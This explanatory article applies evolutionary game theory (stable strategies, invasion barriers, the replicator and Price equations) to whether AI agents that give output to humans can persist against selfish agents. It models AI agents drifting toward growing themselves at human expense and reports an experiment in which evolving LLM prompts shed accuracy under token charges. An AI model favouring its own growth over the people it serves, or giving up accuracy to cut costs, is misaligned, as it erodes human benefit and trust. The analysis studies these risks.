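# Evolutionary Stability and AI Alignment: Whether a Population of Aligned Agents Can Last under Selection and Mutation

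## Selection, inheritance and mutation in a population of agents

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how common different behaviours become in a population when individuals that do well leave more copies of themselves. It uses the mathematics of game theory, which deals with situations where one party's result depends on what the others do, but it drops the assumption that the players reason about their choices. Each individual has a *type*, which is a way of behaving that its copies inherit unless a *mutation* changes it. A type's *fitness* is the rate at which it leaves copies, and the state of the population at any moment is the list of each type's share.

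Selection, inheritance and mutation do not require genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that evolution may be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms over time. An AI agent's type might be a page of instructions, which an operator might copy by starting a second agent with the same page. If following those instructions means serving humans, and serving humans reduces the agent's own growth, can a population of such agents last?

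The tools for answering come from biology. R. A. Fisher argued in 1930 that the two sexes stay roughly equal in number because whichever is rarer leaves more grandchildren. An individual's fitness therefore depends on the make-up of the population around it. This idea took its modern form in work on why animals fight with restraint. In many snake species, males wrestle for mates without using their fangs, although one might expect the more dangerous fighter to win and breed. Biologists usually explained such restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, objected that this explanation seems to assume selection between whole groups, which works only in rather special circumstances, and looked instead for an advantage to the individual animal.

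Maynard Smith and Price wrote down five fighting strategies, simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing, and tabulated the average payoff to each side, counted as a contribution to reproductive success. In such a table, called a *payoff matrix*, the row gives the type that receives the payoff and the column gives its opponent. Their "Hawk" always fights dangerously, while their "Mouse" retreats at once from a dangerous attack. Among Mice, a Hawk averages 80.0 per contest and a Mouse 29.0, so Hawks spread. Among Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so Hawks decline. Which of the two is fitter therefore depends on how common each is. Maynard Smith and Price defined an *evolutionarily stable strategy* as one that no mutant strategy can outperform once most of the population has adopted it.

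The idea that machines might evolve in the same way goes back to the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin among the Machines", according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). The recent worry is that AI systems competing for customers and computing power will come to behave in whatever way wins them more of both, at human expense. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, separate "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Others see little to fear. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection on AI systems rewards usefulness, which is close to the opposite of selfishness. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, and partly about what selection would reward if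 they did, a question small games can help with.

### Two games

In this model, each agent produces one unit of output whenever it trades with a partner, and nothing otherwise. An *aligned agent* gives a fraction s of its output to humans and puts the rest into its own growth. A *selfish agent* puts all of its output into growth; "selfish" describes where the output goes and implies no motive. The share of the population that is aligned is x. Agents meet at random, so x is also the chance that a given agent's partner is aligned. The probability of a mutation is μ, where a mutation is any change of type during copying or revision, including deliberate changes by the agent itself or anyone else.

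In the *open-trade game*, all agents trade with each other. Aligned fitness is 1 − s and selfish fitness is 1, whatever the value of x. In the *closed-trade game*, aligned agents trade only with aligned agents, so selfish agents can trade only with each other. An aligned agent finds a willing partner with probability x and a selfish agent with probability 1 − x, so aligned fitness is (1 − s)x and selfish fitness is 1 − x.

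| Payoff to | Open trade, partner aligned | Open trade, partner selfish | Closed trade, partner aligned | Closed trade, partner selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned agent | 1 − s | 1 − s | 1 − s | 0 |
| Selfish agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The closed-trade game reduces a larger model from *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) to two types of agent. In the full model, farming agents must exchange barley and hops before anyone can make beer. Chassang writes the two fitnesses as (1 − s)(1 − u) and u, where u is the selfish share; substituting x = 1 − u gives the formulas above. The two-type game keeps one strong assumption of the full model, that agents can see each other's type before they decide whether to trade. Without this assumption, the aligned agents would not know whom to refuse.

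The main solution concept in ordinary game theory is the *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In the open-trade game, a player who switches from aligned to selfish always gains s, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to be selfish. The closed-trade game has three equilibria. In the first, both players are aligned, and a player who turned selfish would lose its trade and drop from 1 − s to 0. In the second, both are selfish, and a player who turned aligned would drop from 1 to 0. In the third, each player is aligned with probability 1/(2 − s), and both strategies have the same expected payoff.

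So closing trade makes alignment a possible equilibrium, but selfishness remains another, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which one a population will reach. Which type is fitter depends on their shares of the population. With s = 0.1 and 90% of agents aligned, aligned fitness is 0.81 and selfish fitness is 0.10. With 40% aligned, aligned fitness is 0.36 and selfish fitness is 0.60. To find out where a population goes from a given start, one has to track how the shares change over time.

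### The open-trade game, generation by generation

The simplest rule for finding the next generation's shares is to multiply each type's current share by its fitness and divide by the population's mean fitness, so that the new shares add up to one. In the open-trade game, the mean fitness is x(1 − s) + (1 − x), or 1 − sx. The aligned share in the next generation is therefore x(1 − s)/(1 − sx), and the selfish share is (1 − x)/(1 − sx).

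Dividing the aligned share by the selfish share cancels the mean fitness, so each generation multiplies the odds of being aligned, x/(1 − x), by 1 − s. If aligned agents give away a tenth of what they make (s = 0.1) and initially make up 99% of the population, the odds start at 99 to 1 and fall by 10% each generation.

| Generation | Odds of being aligned | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99% |
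| 10 | 34.5 | 97% |
| 20 | 12.0 | 92% |
| 30 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 44 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 60 | 0.18 | 15% |

After about 44 generations, the aligned agents have lost their majority. The early rows can be misleading, because an observer who checked after ten generations would find 97% of agents aligned and might call the population stable. By then the odds have already fallen by nearly two thirds, and they have been falling at the same rate throughout. The calculation assumes that no mutation occurs after the first selfish agents appear and that no agent changes its behaviour. The aligned agents lose ground because the selfish ones copy themselves faster.

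### Fitness is not human benefit

Mean fitness in the open-trade game is 1 − sx, and humans receive sx per agent, so the two always add up to one. As the aligned share falls from 99% to 49%, mean fitness rises from 0.901 to 0.951 and human receipts fall from 0.099 to 0.049. This rise in mean fitness is an example of what biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem, which does not cover effects on anyone outside the population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of the theorem for types of constant fitness. Without mutation, mean fitness grows each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, and variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall.

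This also distinguishes the problem from the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known puzzle about cooperation. In that game each player gains by defecting, but two cooperators earn more than two defectors, so a group of cooperators can outgrow a group of defectors. A group of aligned agents has no such advantage over a group of selfish ones, because two aligned agents earn 1 − s each while two selfish agents earn 1 each, in both the open and the closed game. Chassang draws the same contrast with theories in which punishing cheats benefits the group as a whole, because what an aligned agent gives to humans leaves the agent population and does not help it grow.

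The games assume a conflict between fitness and benefit, in that s enters as a pure cost. But in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that a gap between the two can also arise without being built in. They ran populations of twenty agents, all built on the same language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. Every round, each agent answered an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population, and each was replaced by an agent with a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned that there was a payment rule.

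In one market, the experimenters fined wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, they ignored errors and charged one unit per token, the small chunk of text in which models produce their output. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Working through a problem uses tokens but also produces right answers, so charging for tokens selected against accuracy. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and used up its opening balance of 1,000 in less than five rounds. Prompts that told the agent to answer without working through the problem survived, including one with the line "Silence is mandatory".

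The task was artificial and the experimenters wrote the market rules, so the result gives no estimate of how often real markets would do this. In the accuracy market, where payment depended on what the customer wanted, selection worked in the customer's favour. Together, the two markets show that an agent's fitness depends on whatever decides which agents get copied, and that human benefit rises with fitness only when those criteria also favour agents that benefit people.

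### Selection and biased copying

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a condition without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant with ten runs. Any study of evolving agents has to consider that the model rewriting the prompts may tend to make them more elaborate, which can change the population even when no type has a fitness advantage.

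An equation due to George Price, the co-author of the 1973 paper on animal conflict, keeps the two causes apart. Let z be any measurable trait and w an agent's relative fitness, that is, its fitness divided by the population mean. Let Δz be the average difference between an agent's offspring and the agent itself. The *Price equation* is then

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The covariance on the right is the selection term. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer. The other term is the average change in the trait from parent to copy, weighted by the parents' fitness. It is zero when copying is faithful or when errors in opposite directions cancel.

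To apply the equation to alignment, let z be 1 for an aligned agent and 0 for a selfish one, so the mean of z is x. Suppose that x = 0.9 and s = 0.1 in the open-trade game, that 2% of aligned agents' offspring turn selfish, and that selfish agents copy themselves perfectly. Allowing errors only from aligned to selfish is a simplification, but it has some basis. Chassang remarks that there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it once it is lost.

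Mean fitness is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. Selection alone would reduce the aligned share to 0.81/0.91, or 89.0%, a loss of about 1.0 percentage point. Copying errors then convert 2% of those aligned agents, which removes about 1.8 more points and leaves the next generation 87.2% aligned. Copying errors therefore reduce the aligned share nearly twice as much as selection does, and a designer of this population would gain more by making copies accurate than by removing the fitness disadvantage of alignment. At x = 0.5, selection has the larger effect, removing 2.6 points while copying errors remove 0.9, because selection acts on differences between agents and these are greatest when the population is evenly split.

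In the closed-trade game with the same numbers, by contrast, selection at x = 0.9 adds 8.6 points to the aligned share and copying errors remove 2.0, so the share rises.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the equation follows from definitions alone and so cannot be used by itself to predict anything. The fitnesses and the error rate have to come from a model or from data. Critics have compared the equation to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what somebody learning the game needs to know. The useful lesson for alignment is similarly basic. The aligned share can fall because aligned agents lose the competition or because their copies stop being aligned, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

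### Three questions about lasting

A single generation, however carefully one accounts for it, does not settle whether alignment lasts. In the open-trade game the outlook is poor on any reading, since selection works against aligned agents at every value of x. The closed-trade game is harder to judge. Selection favours whichever side has a sufficient majority, so an aligned population might push back each mutant that appears alone and still give way when several appear close together. "Stable" can therefore mean at least three things:

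1. If a few selfish agents appear in a population that is otherwise entirely aligned, does selection remove them?
2. If copying turns some aligned agents' offspring selfish in every generation, does an aligned majority survive, and how large is it?
3. If the population is finite and mutations are rare but never stop, what fraction of the long run does it spend aligned?

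## The invasion test for an evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) lets us determine from the payoff matrix whether selection removes a few selfish agents from an otherwise aligned population, without following the population through time. They informally defined an ESS as a strategy that no mutant outperforms once most of the population has adopted it. This definition is vague about mutants that do equally well, so they also gave an exact one.

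Write u(p, q) for the average payoff to an individual that plays strategy p against an opponent that plays q. A strategy can be *pure*, which means always behaving in the same way, or *mixed*, which means choosing between behaviours with fixed probabilities. A strategy p is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy q:

1. The equilibrium condition: u(p, p) ≥ u(q, p). Against p, the mutant does no better than p does.
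2. The tie-break condition: if u(q, p) = u(p, p), then u(p, q) > u(q, q). If the mutant does equally well against p, then p does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

The equilibrium condition alone means that both players playing p is a Nash equilibrium. Maynard Smith and Price added the tie-break because a mutant that matches the incumbents' payoff can become more common by chance. Once mutants meet each other often, their payoff against other mutants begins to matter.

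In the open-trade game, alignment fails the test because a selfish agent always earns s more than an aligned one, which violates the equilibrium condition for any s above zero. Selfishness passes the test because of this same advantage.

The size of s does not change this result, but it strongly affects how long alignment takes to disappear. The aligned majority that lasted about 44 generations with s = 0.1 would last about 4,600 with s = 0.001. A strategy that fails the test may still last a long time, and the test does not measure how long.

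### Three forms of the same test

The two conditions look like an odd pair until one works out the payoffs in a mixed population, as Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, did. Suppose that mutants playing q make up a share ε of the population, that everyone else plays p, and that individuals meet at random. Each individual then meets an incumbent with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. Subtracting the mutant's expected payoff from the incumbent's gives

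incumbent's advantage = (1 − ε)a + εb,

where a = u(p, p) − u(q, p) is the incumbent's lead in encounters with incumbents, and b = u(p, q) − u(q, q) is its lead in encounters with mutants.

When ε is small, almost all the weight is on a. If a is positive, the incumbents do better for small enough ε, whatever b is. If a is negative, rare mutants do better and the invasion succeeds. If a is zero, the incumbents do better only if b is positive. So the two conditions hold exactly when p does better than q in every mixture that contains a small enough share of q. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, made this comparison the definition of evolutionary stability.

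Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, proved that a third form is equivalent. Let y be the population's average behaviour, so that y = (1 − ε)p + εq. The population's mean payoff is u(y, y), which is the incumbents' payoff weighted by 1 − ε plus the mutants' payoff weighted by ε. Subtracting this from the incumbents' payoff leaves

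u(p, y) − u(y, y) = ε[u(p, y) − u(q, y)].

The right-hand side is positive exactly when incumbents do better than mutants. An ESS is therefore a strategy that earns more than the population mean in every nearby state. Mathematicians use this property, called *local superiority*, to prove that a disturbed population returns to an ESS under the standard equation for selection.

To check local superiority numerically, take s = 0.1 and a population in which 90% of agents are aligned. The aligned agents' payoff is above the population mean in the closed-trade game (0.81 against 0.739) and below it in the open-trade game (0.90 against 0.91).

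### The invasion barrier

"Small enough" needs a number. If a is positive and b is negative, the incumbents' advantage shrinks as the mutants' share grows, and it reaches zero at

ε = a/(a − b).

This share is the *invasion barrier* against that mutant. Selection removes the mutants if their share is below the barrier and favours them if it is above. If a is positive and b is not negative, the incumbents do better at every share and the barrier is 100%.

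Different mutants can face different barriers, but for an ESS in a game with finitely many pure strategies, one positive barrier holds against all of them. Weibull (1995) gives a proof in the textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* and explains why this matters in practice. A real population has a finite number n of members, so the smallest possible invasion has a share of 1/n. If barriers could be arbitrarily close to zero, then in a population of any size some mutant could get past its barrier with a single individual.

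In the closed-trade game, the two types never trade with each other, so a selfish mutant among aligned agents gives a = 1 − s and b = −1. All-aligned is therefore an ESS, with an invasion barrier of (1 − s)/(2 − s). The same calculation with the roles reversed shows that all-selfish is also an ESS, with a barrier of 1/(2 − s) against aligned mutants.

| Fraction given to humans, s | Selfish share that an all-aligned population can repel | Aligned share that an all-selfish population can repel |
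|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 47.4% | below 52.6% |
| 0.25 | below 42.9% | below 57.1% |
| 0.5 | below 33.3% | below 66.7% |
| 0.9 | below 9.1% | below 90.9% |

The selfish state always has the higher barrier, because selfish agents that trade with each other grow at the full rate. But the aligned state's barrier is also high. With s = 0.1, selection would restore alignment even if nearly half the population turned selfish at once.

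The table also shows that greater generosity lowers the barrier. In an all-aligned population, humans receive s per agent. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 gives them five times as much but lowers the barrier by less than a third. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 gives them less than twice as much but removes nearly three quarters of the remaining barrier. A designer who could choose s would therefore have good reason to set it well below the maximum.

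Suppose instead that a mutant behaves selfishly in only a fraction r of its encounters and as an aligned agent in the rest, and that partners can see which behaviour to expect. Its barrier is (1 − s)/((2 − s)r). With s = 0.5, a mutant that is selfish in half its encounters has to exceed two thirds of the population, twice the share that a wholly selfish mutant needs. Whether a mutant can invade depends on the overall frequency of selfish behaviour, so the wholly selfish mutant is the hardest to repel and the figures in the table are the minimum.

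Chassang derives the same threshold in the full farming model, for a population whose members refuse every partner with different principles. Mutants can trade only with each other, so their fitness is at most their share of the population, while the incumbents' fitness is (1 − s)(1 − ε).

### Hawk–Dove and the tie-break

In both trading games, the equilibrium condition alone determines whether the pure strategies are stable. The standard example of a game where the tie-break decides stability is Hawk–Dove, a simplified version of the animal contests that Maynard Smith and Price simulated. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its payoff by 4. A Dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so its average payoff is −1. When two Doves meet,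 each has an even chance of getting the prize, so its average payoff is 1.

| Payoff to | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is an ESS. Among Hawks, a Dove earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1; among Doves, a Hawk earns 2 while the Doves earn 1. That leaves mixed strategies. Suppose that incumbents play Hawk with probability p. If Hawk and Dove earned different payoffs against them, whichever earned more could invade. The two payoffs must therefore be equal:

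−p + 2(1 − p) = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2.

Against an incumbent that plays Hawk half the time, every strategy earns exactly 1/2, so every mutant ties. For a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, the incumbent's lead in encounters with the mutant is

u(p, q) − u(q, q) = 2(p − q)².

The squared term in the formula is positive unless p and q are equal, so p = 1/2 passes the tie-break against every mutant. For example, a pure Hawk earns −1 against another Hawk, while the incumbent earns −1/2 against a Hawk. A pure Dove earns 1 against another Dove, while the incumbent earns 1.5 against a Dove. The incumbent leads by 1/2 in both cases, which matches the formula.

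The closed-trade game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player is aligned with probability p = 1/(2 − s). Every mutant ties against the incumbents, so stability depends on how each type does against the mutant. If the mutant is aligned with probability q, the incumbent's lead in these encounters is −(2 − s)(p − q)². This is negative, so every mutant does better against its own kind than the incumbent does against it, and the equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable. Players in this game do better by matching the others, so a population that departs from the mixture moves further away, toward all aligned or none aligned. In Hawk–Dove the corresponding lead is positive because players do better by differing from the others, which allows a mixture to last.

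In a *strict* Nash equilibrium, anyone who switches strategy does worse, so ties never arise and the strategy is automatically an ESS. Every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium, because the definition of an ESS includes the equilibrium condition. But an ESS need not be strict, as in the Hawk–Dove mixture, and a Nash equilibrium need not be an ESS, as in the closed-trade mixture.

### Strategies and states

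"Half Hawks" can describe two different populations. In one, every animal chooses Hawk or Dove at random, with equal probability, before each contest. The population then has one mixed strategy, which is called an evolutionarily stable *strategy* if it passes the test. In the other, half the animals always play Hawk and half always play Dove, and a mix of types that passes is called an evolutionarily stable *state*. Taylor and Jonker wrote their definition for states, but their mathematics treats the two cases alike because a random opponent plays Hawk half the time in both.

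If 10% of agents are always selfish, selection can act on them immediately, but if every agent behaves selfishly in 10% of its encounters, all agents have the same type and selection has no variation to act on until a mutant appears. An inspector who recorded only the overall rate of selfish behaviour would measure 10% in both populations.

Taylor and Jonker also found states that fail the ESS test even though a disturbed population returns to them. In one game with three types, they started from the state where all types have equal fitness and added a small group of types 1 and 2 in the ratio 18 to 17. The newcomers had higher average fitness than the incumbents, so the state was not an ESS. But within the group, type 2 did far better than type 1, so the group's proportions changed before it could benefit, and the population circled back to its starting state.

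The newcomers could have kept their advantage only by transferring some of type 2's gains to type 1. Taylor and Jonker conclude that an ESS is secure against such concerted action, and that a state that is stable when everyone acts alone may not be. Animals seldom transfer fitness to unrelated animals of another type. AI agents could do so more easily by sharing money or computing power, which is a reason to prefer the stricter ESS test for them.

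### Games with several ESSs, or none

The closed-trade game has two ESSs, and the test cannot rank them. A population's starting point determines which one it reaches. Maynard Smith gives an example from animal displays in which the contestant that waits longer wins. Suppose both animals can see some difference between their positions, such as which arrived first. "Persist if you were first, give way if you were second" is an ESS even if arriving first has no effect on who would win a long contest. The reverse rule is also an ESS, and whichever rule is established first will last indefinitely.

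Other games have no ESS. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's paper, John Haigh shows that a game with two pure strategies has at least one, while a game with three may have none. The usual example is Rock–Paper–Scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Any population that favours one move can be invaded by the move that beats it, so the only remaining candidate is the strategy that plays each move a third of the time. A mutant that always plays Rock averages 0 against this strategy, the same as the strategy averages against itself. The tie-break then requires the incumbent to do strictly better against Rock than Rock does against itself. Both average 0, so the strategy is not an ESS.

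It fails only because a mutant can do as well as the incumbents, and no mutant can do better. A strategy is *neutrally stable* if it meets the equilibrium condition and a weaker tie-break, u(p, q) ≥ u(q, q). Selection neither removes a tied mutant from such a population nor helps it spread. Some games have no neutrally stable strategy. Weibull describes one, a variant of Rock–Paper–Scissors in which a draw pays as much as a win.

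In the original ESS paper, Maynard Smith and Price listed "Retaliator" as an ESS in their simulation, but by the exact definition on the next page it is only neutrally stable against Mouse. Retaliator fights conventionally unless the opponent attacks dangerously. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Mouse did as well against Retaliator as Retaliator itself did, and in their table the two strategies each average 29.0 against themselves and against each other.

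Such ties would be common among AI agents, because differently worded instructions can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the aligned agents in the closed-trade game come in two such versions, which trade with each other and refuse selfish agents. Neither version is an ESS, because the two tie in every respect, but this doesn't mean that alignment is unstable.

All possible mixtures of the two aligned versions form an *evolutionarily stable set*, a closed set of strategies that is stable as a whole. Each member of the set does at least as well against any nearby strategy as that strategy does against itself, and strictly better if the nearby strategy lies outside the set. The shares of the two versions can drift, but a small selfish group does worse than both. The argument depends on the versions being alike in what they refuse as well as in what they give. An aligned agent that stopped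 refusing selfish partners would also do as well as the others at first, but its spread could let selfish agents invade.

Another way to weaken the test is to restrict the mutants. Weibull reports a proposal by the economist Jeroen Swinkels for settings where mutations come from deliberate experiments by individuals or firms. Someone with foresight would choose a new strategy that is a best reply to the population that includes the newcomers. Swinkels therefore tests a strategy only against mutants that meet this condition. The even mixture in Rock–Paper–Scissors passes, because if a group of Rock players arrived, the best reply to the new population would be Paper, so nobody with foresight would have arrived as Rock. The closed-trade result stays the same, because selfishness is a best reply only when the selfish share has reached the barrier. This version suits mutations that a careful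 designer introduces, but it would be a poor guide where instructions also change by accident.

### Stable strategies can be bad for the population

None of these tests requires an ESS to make the population better off. In Hawk–Dove, individuals get an average payoff of 1/2 at the ESS, but would each get 1 if they all played Dove. In the waiting contests, Maynard Smith found an ESS in which each animal picks its waiting time at random, usually short and occasionally very long. On average, the animals lose as much by waiting as they gain from the prize. The group would do better if every animal's random wait were very short.

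The closed-trade game has the same feature, and humans benefit from it. Both partners in that game always earn equal payoffs. Weibull shows that in games of this kind the ESSs are exactly the local peaks of mean payoff, the points from which every small change lowers the average. Mean payoff in the closed-trade game is (1 − s)x² + (1 − x)². With s = 0.1, it is 1.00 when all agents are selfish and 0.90 when all are aligned. It falls to a minimum of 0.47 when 52.6% of agents are aligned.

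An all-aligned population is therefore at the lower of two peaks. An economist who counted only the agents' own growth would call this an inefficient convention and look for a way out of it. For humans, the growth the agents give up is their contribution to human welfare, and the valley between the peaks protects that contribution. The open-trade game has no such valley, so nothing keeps the population aligned.

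### What the test assumes

The invasion barrier of 47% applies to only one kind of mutant at a time. Weibull uses Hawk–Dove to show what can go wrong when two kinds arrive together. With the payoffs given earlier, suppose that 90% of animals play the ESS, 2% always play Hawk and 8% always play Dove. The population then plays Hawk 47% of the time, and Hawks earn 0.59, ESS players 0.56 and Doves 0.53. The Hawk mutants do better than the incumbents because the Doves give them easier opponents. They could not have done so if they had arrived alone. Weibull's uniform barrier still ensures that at least one of the two mutants does worse than the incumbents, but the mutant that people were worried about may still do better.

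The test also assumes that mutants are rare when they arrive. This is reasonable for errors in copying genes, which happen to one animal at a time, but less reasonable for agents that share instructions, because an operator can change those instructions for many agents at once. If a faulty revision turned 40% of the agents selfish in a closed-trade population with s = 0.5, the selfish share would be above the barrier of one third, and selection would increase it until all the agents were selfish. The same could happen after two smaller revisions if the second came before selection had undone the first.

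Finally, the calculation treats fitness as an expected payoff. According to Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in a handbook chapter also titled *Evolutionary Game Theory*, this requires individuals to meet in random pairs and the population to be so large that chance has no effect on the averages. Chassang considers the one-off test the right way to check whether a population can repel a direct invasion, but a poor predictor of the long run when the population is finite and mutations keep occurring. In a closed-trade population of ten agents with s = 0.5, four selfish mutants are enough to outgrow the six remaining aligned agents. If every agent has some independent chance of turning selfish each generation, four will eventually do so at once.

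## How shares change under selection: the replicator equation

The invasion test compares payoffs at a single moment. Predicting how a population changes over time requires an equation for the share of each type. Taylor and Jonker derived the standard one, the replicator equation, by assuming only that each type grows exponentially at a rate equal to its fitness.

Let nᵢ be the number of agents of type i and N the size of the whole population, so that the type's share is xᵢ = nᵢ/N. If type i grows at the rate fᵢ, the whole population grows at the average rate f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ. A share is a ratio, and the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom. Therefore

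dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the *replicator equation*. It depends only on differences in fitness, so a subsidy that raises every type's growth by the same amount does not change the shares. Because of the factor xᵢ, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so selection alone cannot bring back aligned agents once they have died out.

When agents meet in random pairs, the payoff matrix A determines their fitness. Type i has fitness (Ax)ᵢ, the average of row i weighted by the shares x, and mean fitness is x·Ax. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that a model in which shares change smoothly describes either an infinitely large population or the average over many populations.

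In the open-trade game, the equation becomes dx/dt = −sx(1 − x), and the odds of being aligned shrink by a factor of e^(−st) over time t. With s = 0.1, a population that starts 99% aligned loses its aligned majority after 46 units of time, compared with 44 generations in the generation-by-generation calculation. The results differ slightly because fitness is now a continuous growth rate, so a type with fitness 1 multiplies by e, about 2.7, in one unit of time.

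### The closed-trade game in continuous time

In the closed-trade game, aligned fitness is (1 − s)x and selfish fitness is 1 − x. Substituting these gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(2 − s)x − 1].

The square bracket is zero at x = 1/(2 − s). Above this divide the aligned share rises towards 100%, and below it the share falls towards zero. The range on each side is the *basin of attraction* of the end state it leads to. With s = 0.1 the divide is at 52.6% aligned and 47.4% selfish, which matches the invasion barrier of 47.4% for selfish mutants.

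The equation also shows how long the journey takes. Integrating it gives

t = [(2 − s)/(1 − s)] ln|(2 − s)x − 1| − ln x − [1/(1 − s)] ln(1 − x) + constant.

| Aligned share at the start (s = 0.1) | Type that takes over | Time until it has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Selfish | 6.1 |
| 50% | Selfish | 9.4 |
| 53% | Aligned | 13.9 |
| 60% | Aligned | 7.5 |
| 90% | Aligned | 2.9 |

Populations near the divide change slowly because the two types are almost equally fit there. A population that starts 53% aligned gains only about 0.2 percentage points in its first unit of time. An observer would have trouble distinguishing it from a population at 52%, where the aligned share is falling toward zero.

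### Rest points and Nash equilibria

A *rest point* is a state that selection leaves unchanged because every type present has the same fitness. Any population with only one type is at rest, including the all-aligned population in the open-trade game, so being at rest is little evidence that a population will last. It is more useful to know what happens after a disturbance. A rest point is *stable* if populations that start close enough to it stay close, and *asymptotically stable* if they also return to it.

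Hofbauer and Sigmund list four results, which game theorists call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
3. If a population that contains every type converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The fourth result holds because, if a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some absent type would earn more than the mean there. Payoffs change smoothly with the shares, so this type would also earn more than the mean in all nearby states. A small share of it would therefore grow exponentially until the population left the neighbourhood.

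None of the four works in reverse. In the open-trade game, the all-aligned state is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. In the closed-trade game, the mixture at the divide is a Nash equilibrium but not stable. Apart from the trivial case where the types always tie, two-type games have only three possible outcomes, all of which appear in this report: one type takes over from any mixture (open trade), the two coexist stably (Hawk–Dove), or the starting share determines the winner (closed trade).

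### Why a population returns to an ESS

An ESS need not be a strict equilibrium, so the second result does not cover every ESS. A separate proof does, and it uses a measure of how far the current state x is from the ESS p, called the *relative entropy*:

H = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/xᵢ).

H is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. By the replicator equation, log xᵢ changes at the rate (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax. Since only the xᵢ in H change over time, and the pᵢ add up to one,

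dH/dt = −Σ pᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax] = −(p·Ax − x·Ax).

The expression in the last bracket is the payoff that strategy p would earn in the current population, minus the population's mean payoff. Local superiority, the third form of the ESS test, requires this difference to be positive in every other state near p. H therefore falls whenever the population is near p but not at it. Because H cannot rise, a population that starts close enough to p stays close and converges to p. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *Lyapunov function*.

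In Hawk–Dove, where p is half Hawks and x is the share of Hawks, H falls at the rate 2(x − ½)². This rate is positive everywhere except at p, so every population that contains both types converges to the even mixture. In the closed-trade game, where p is the all-aligned state and x is the share of aligned agents, H is −log x. It falls at the rate (1 − x)[(2 − s)x − 1], which is positive only above the divide. The proof guarantees that a population returns to an ESS from some neighbourhood of it, and in this game that neighbourhood extends to the edge of the basin.

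Taylor and Jonker published the first version of this result in 1978, for what they called a *regular* ESS, in which every absent type would earn strictly less than the types present. They approximated the equation near p by a linear one and showed that deviations from p die away in that approximation. A year later, Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund proved that every ESS, regular or not, is asymptotically stable. Their proof used the product of the shares xᵢ, each raised to the power pᵢ. The logarithm of this product is −H plus a constant. They also credited Christopher Zeeman with a proof that was then unpublished.

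An ESS in which every type is present, as in Hawk–Dove, attracts the population after any disturbance that leaves all the types alive. Taylor and Jonker also claimed that every regular ESS in a matrix game attracts the population after any disturbance that leaves the ESS's own types alive. This is not true in general, because the closed-trade game has two regular ESSs and each attracts only populations that start on its own side.

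### An attracting state that fails the ESS test

Taylor and Jonker's own three-type example showed that the converse of the theorem is false. A game of Zeeman's is a clearer example, because its attracting mixture fails the test while a second state passes it.

| Payoff to | Against type 1 | Against type 2 | Against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Type 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Type 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

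When the three types have equal shares, each earns 2/3, so the equal mixture is a rest point. The linear approximation near it has eigenvalues −1/3 ± i√2/3. Because the real part is negative, small deviations shrink by the factor e^(−t/3), and because there is an imaginary part, they rotate as they shrink. One turn takes about 13 units of time, after which about 1% of the deviation is left.

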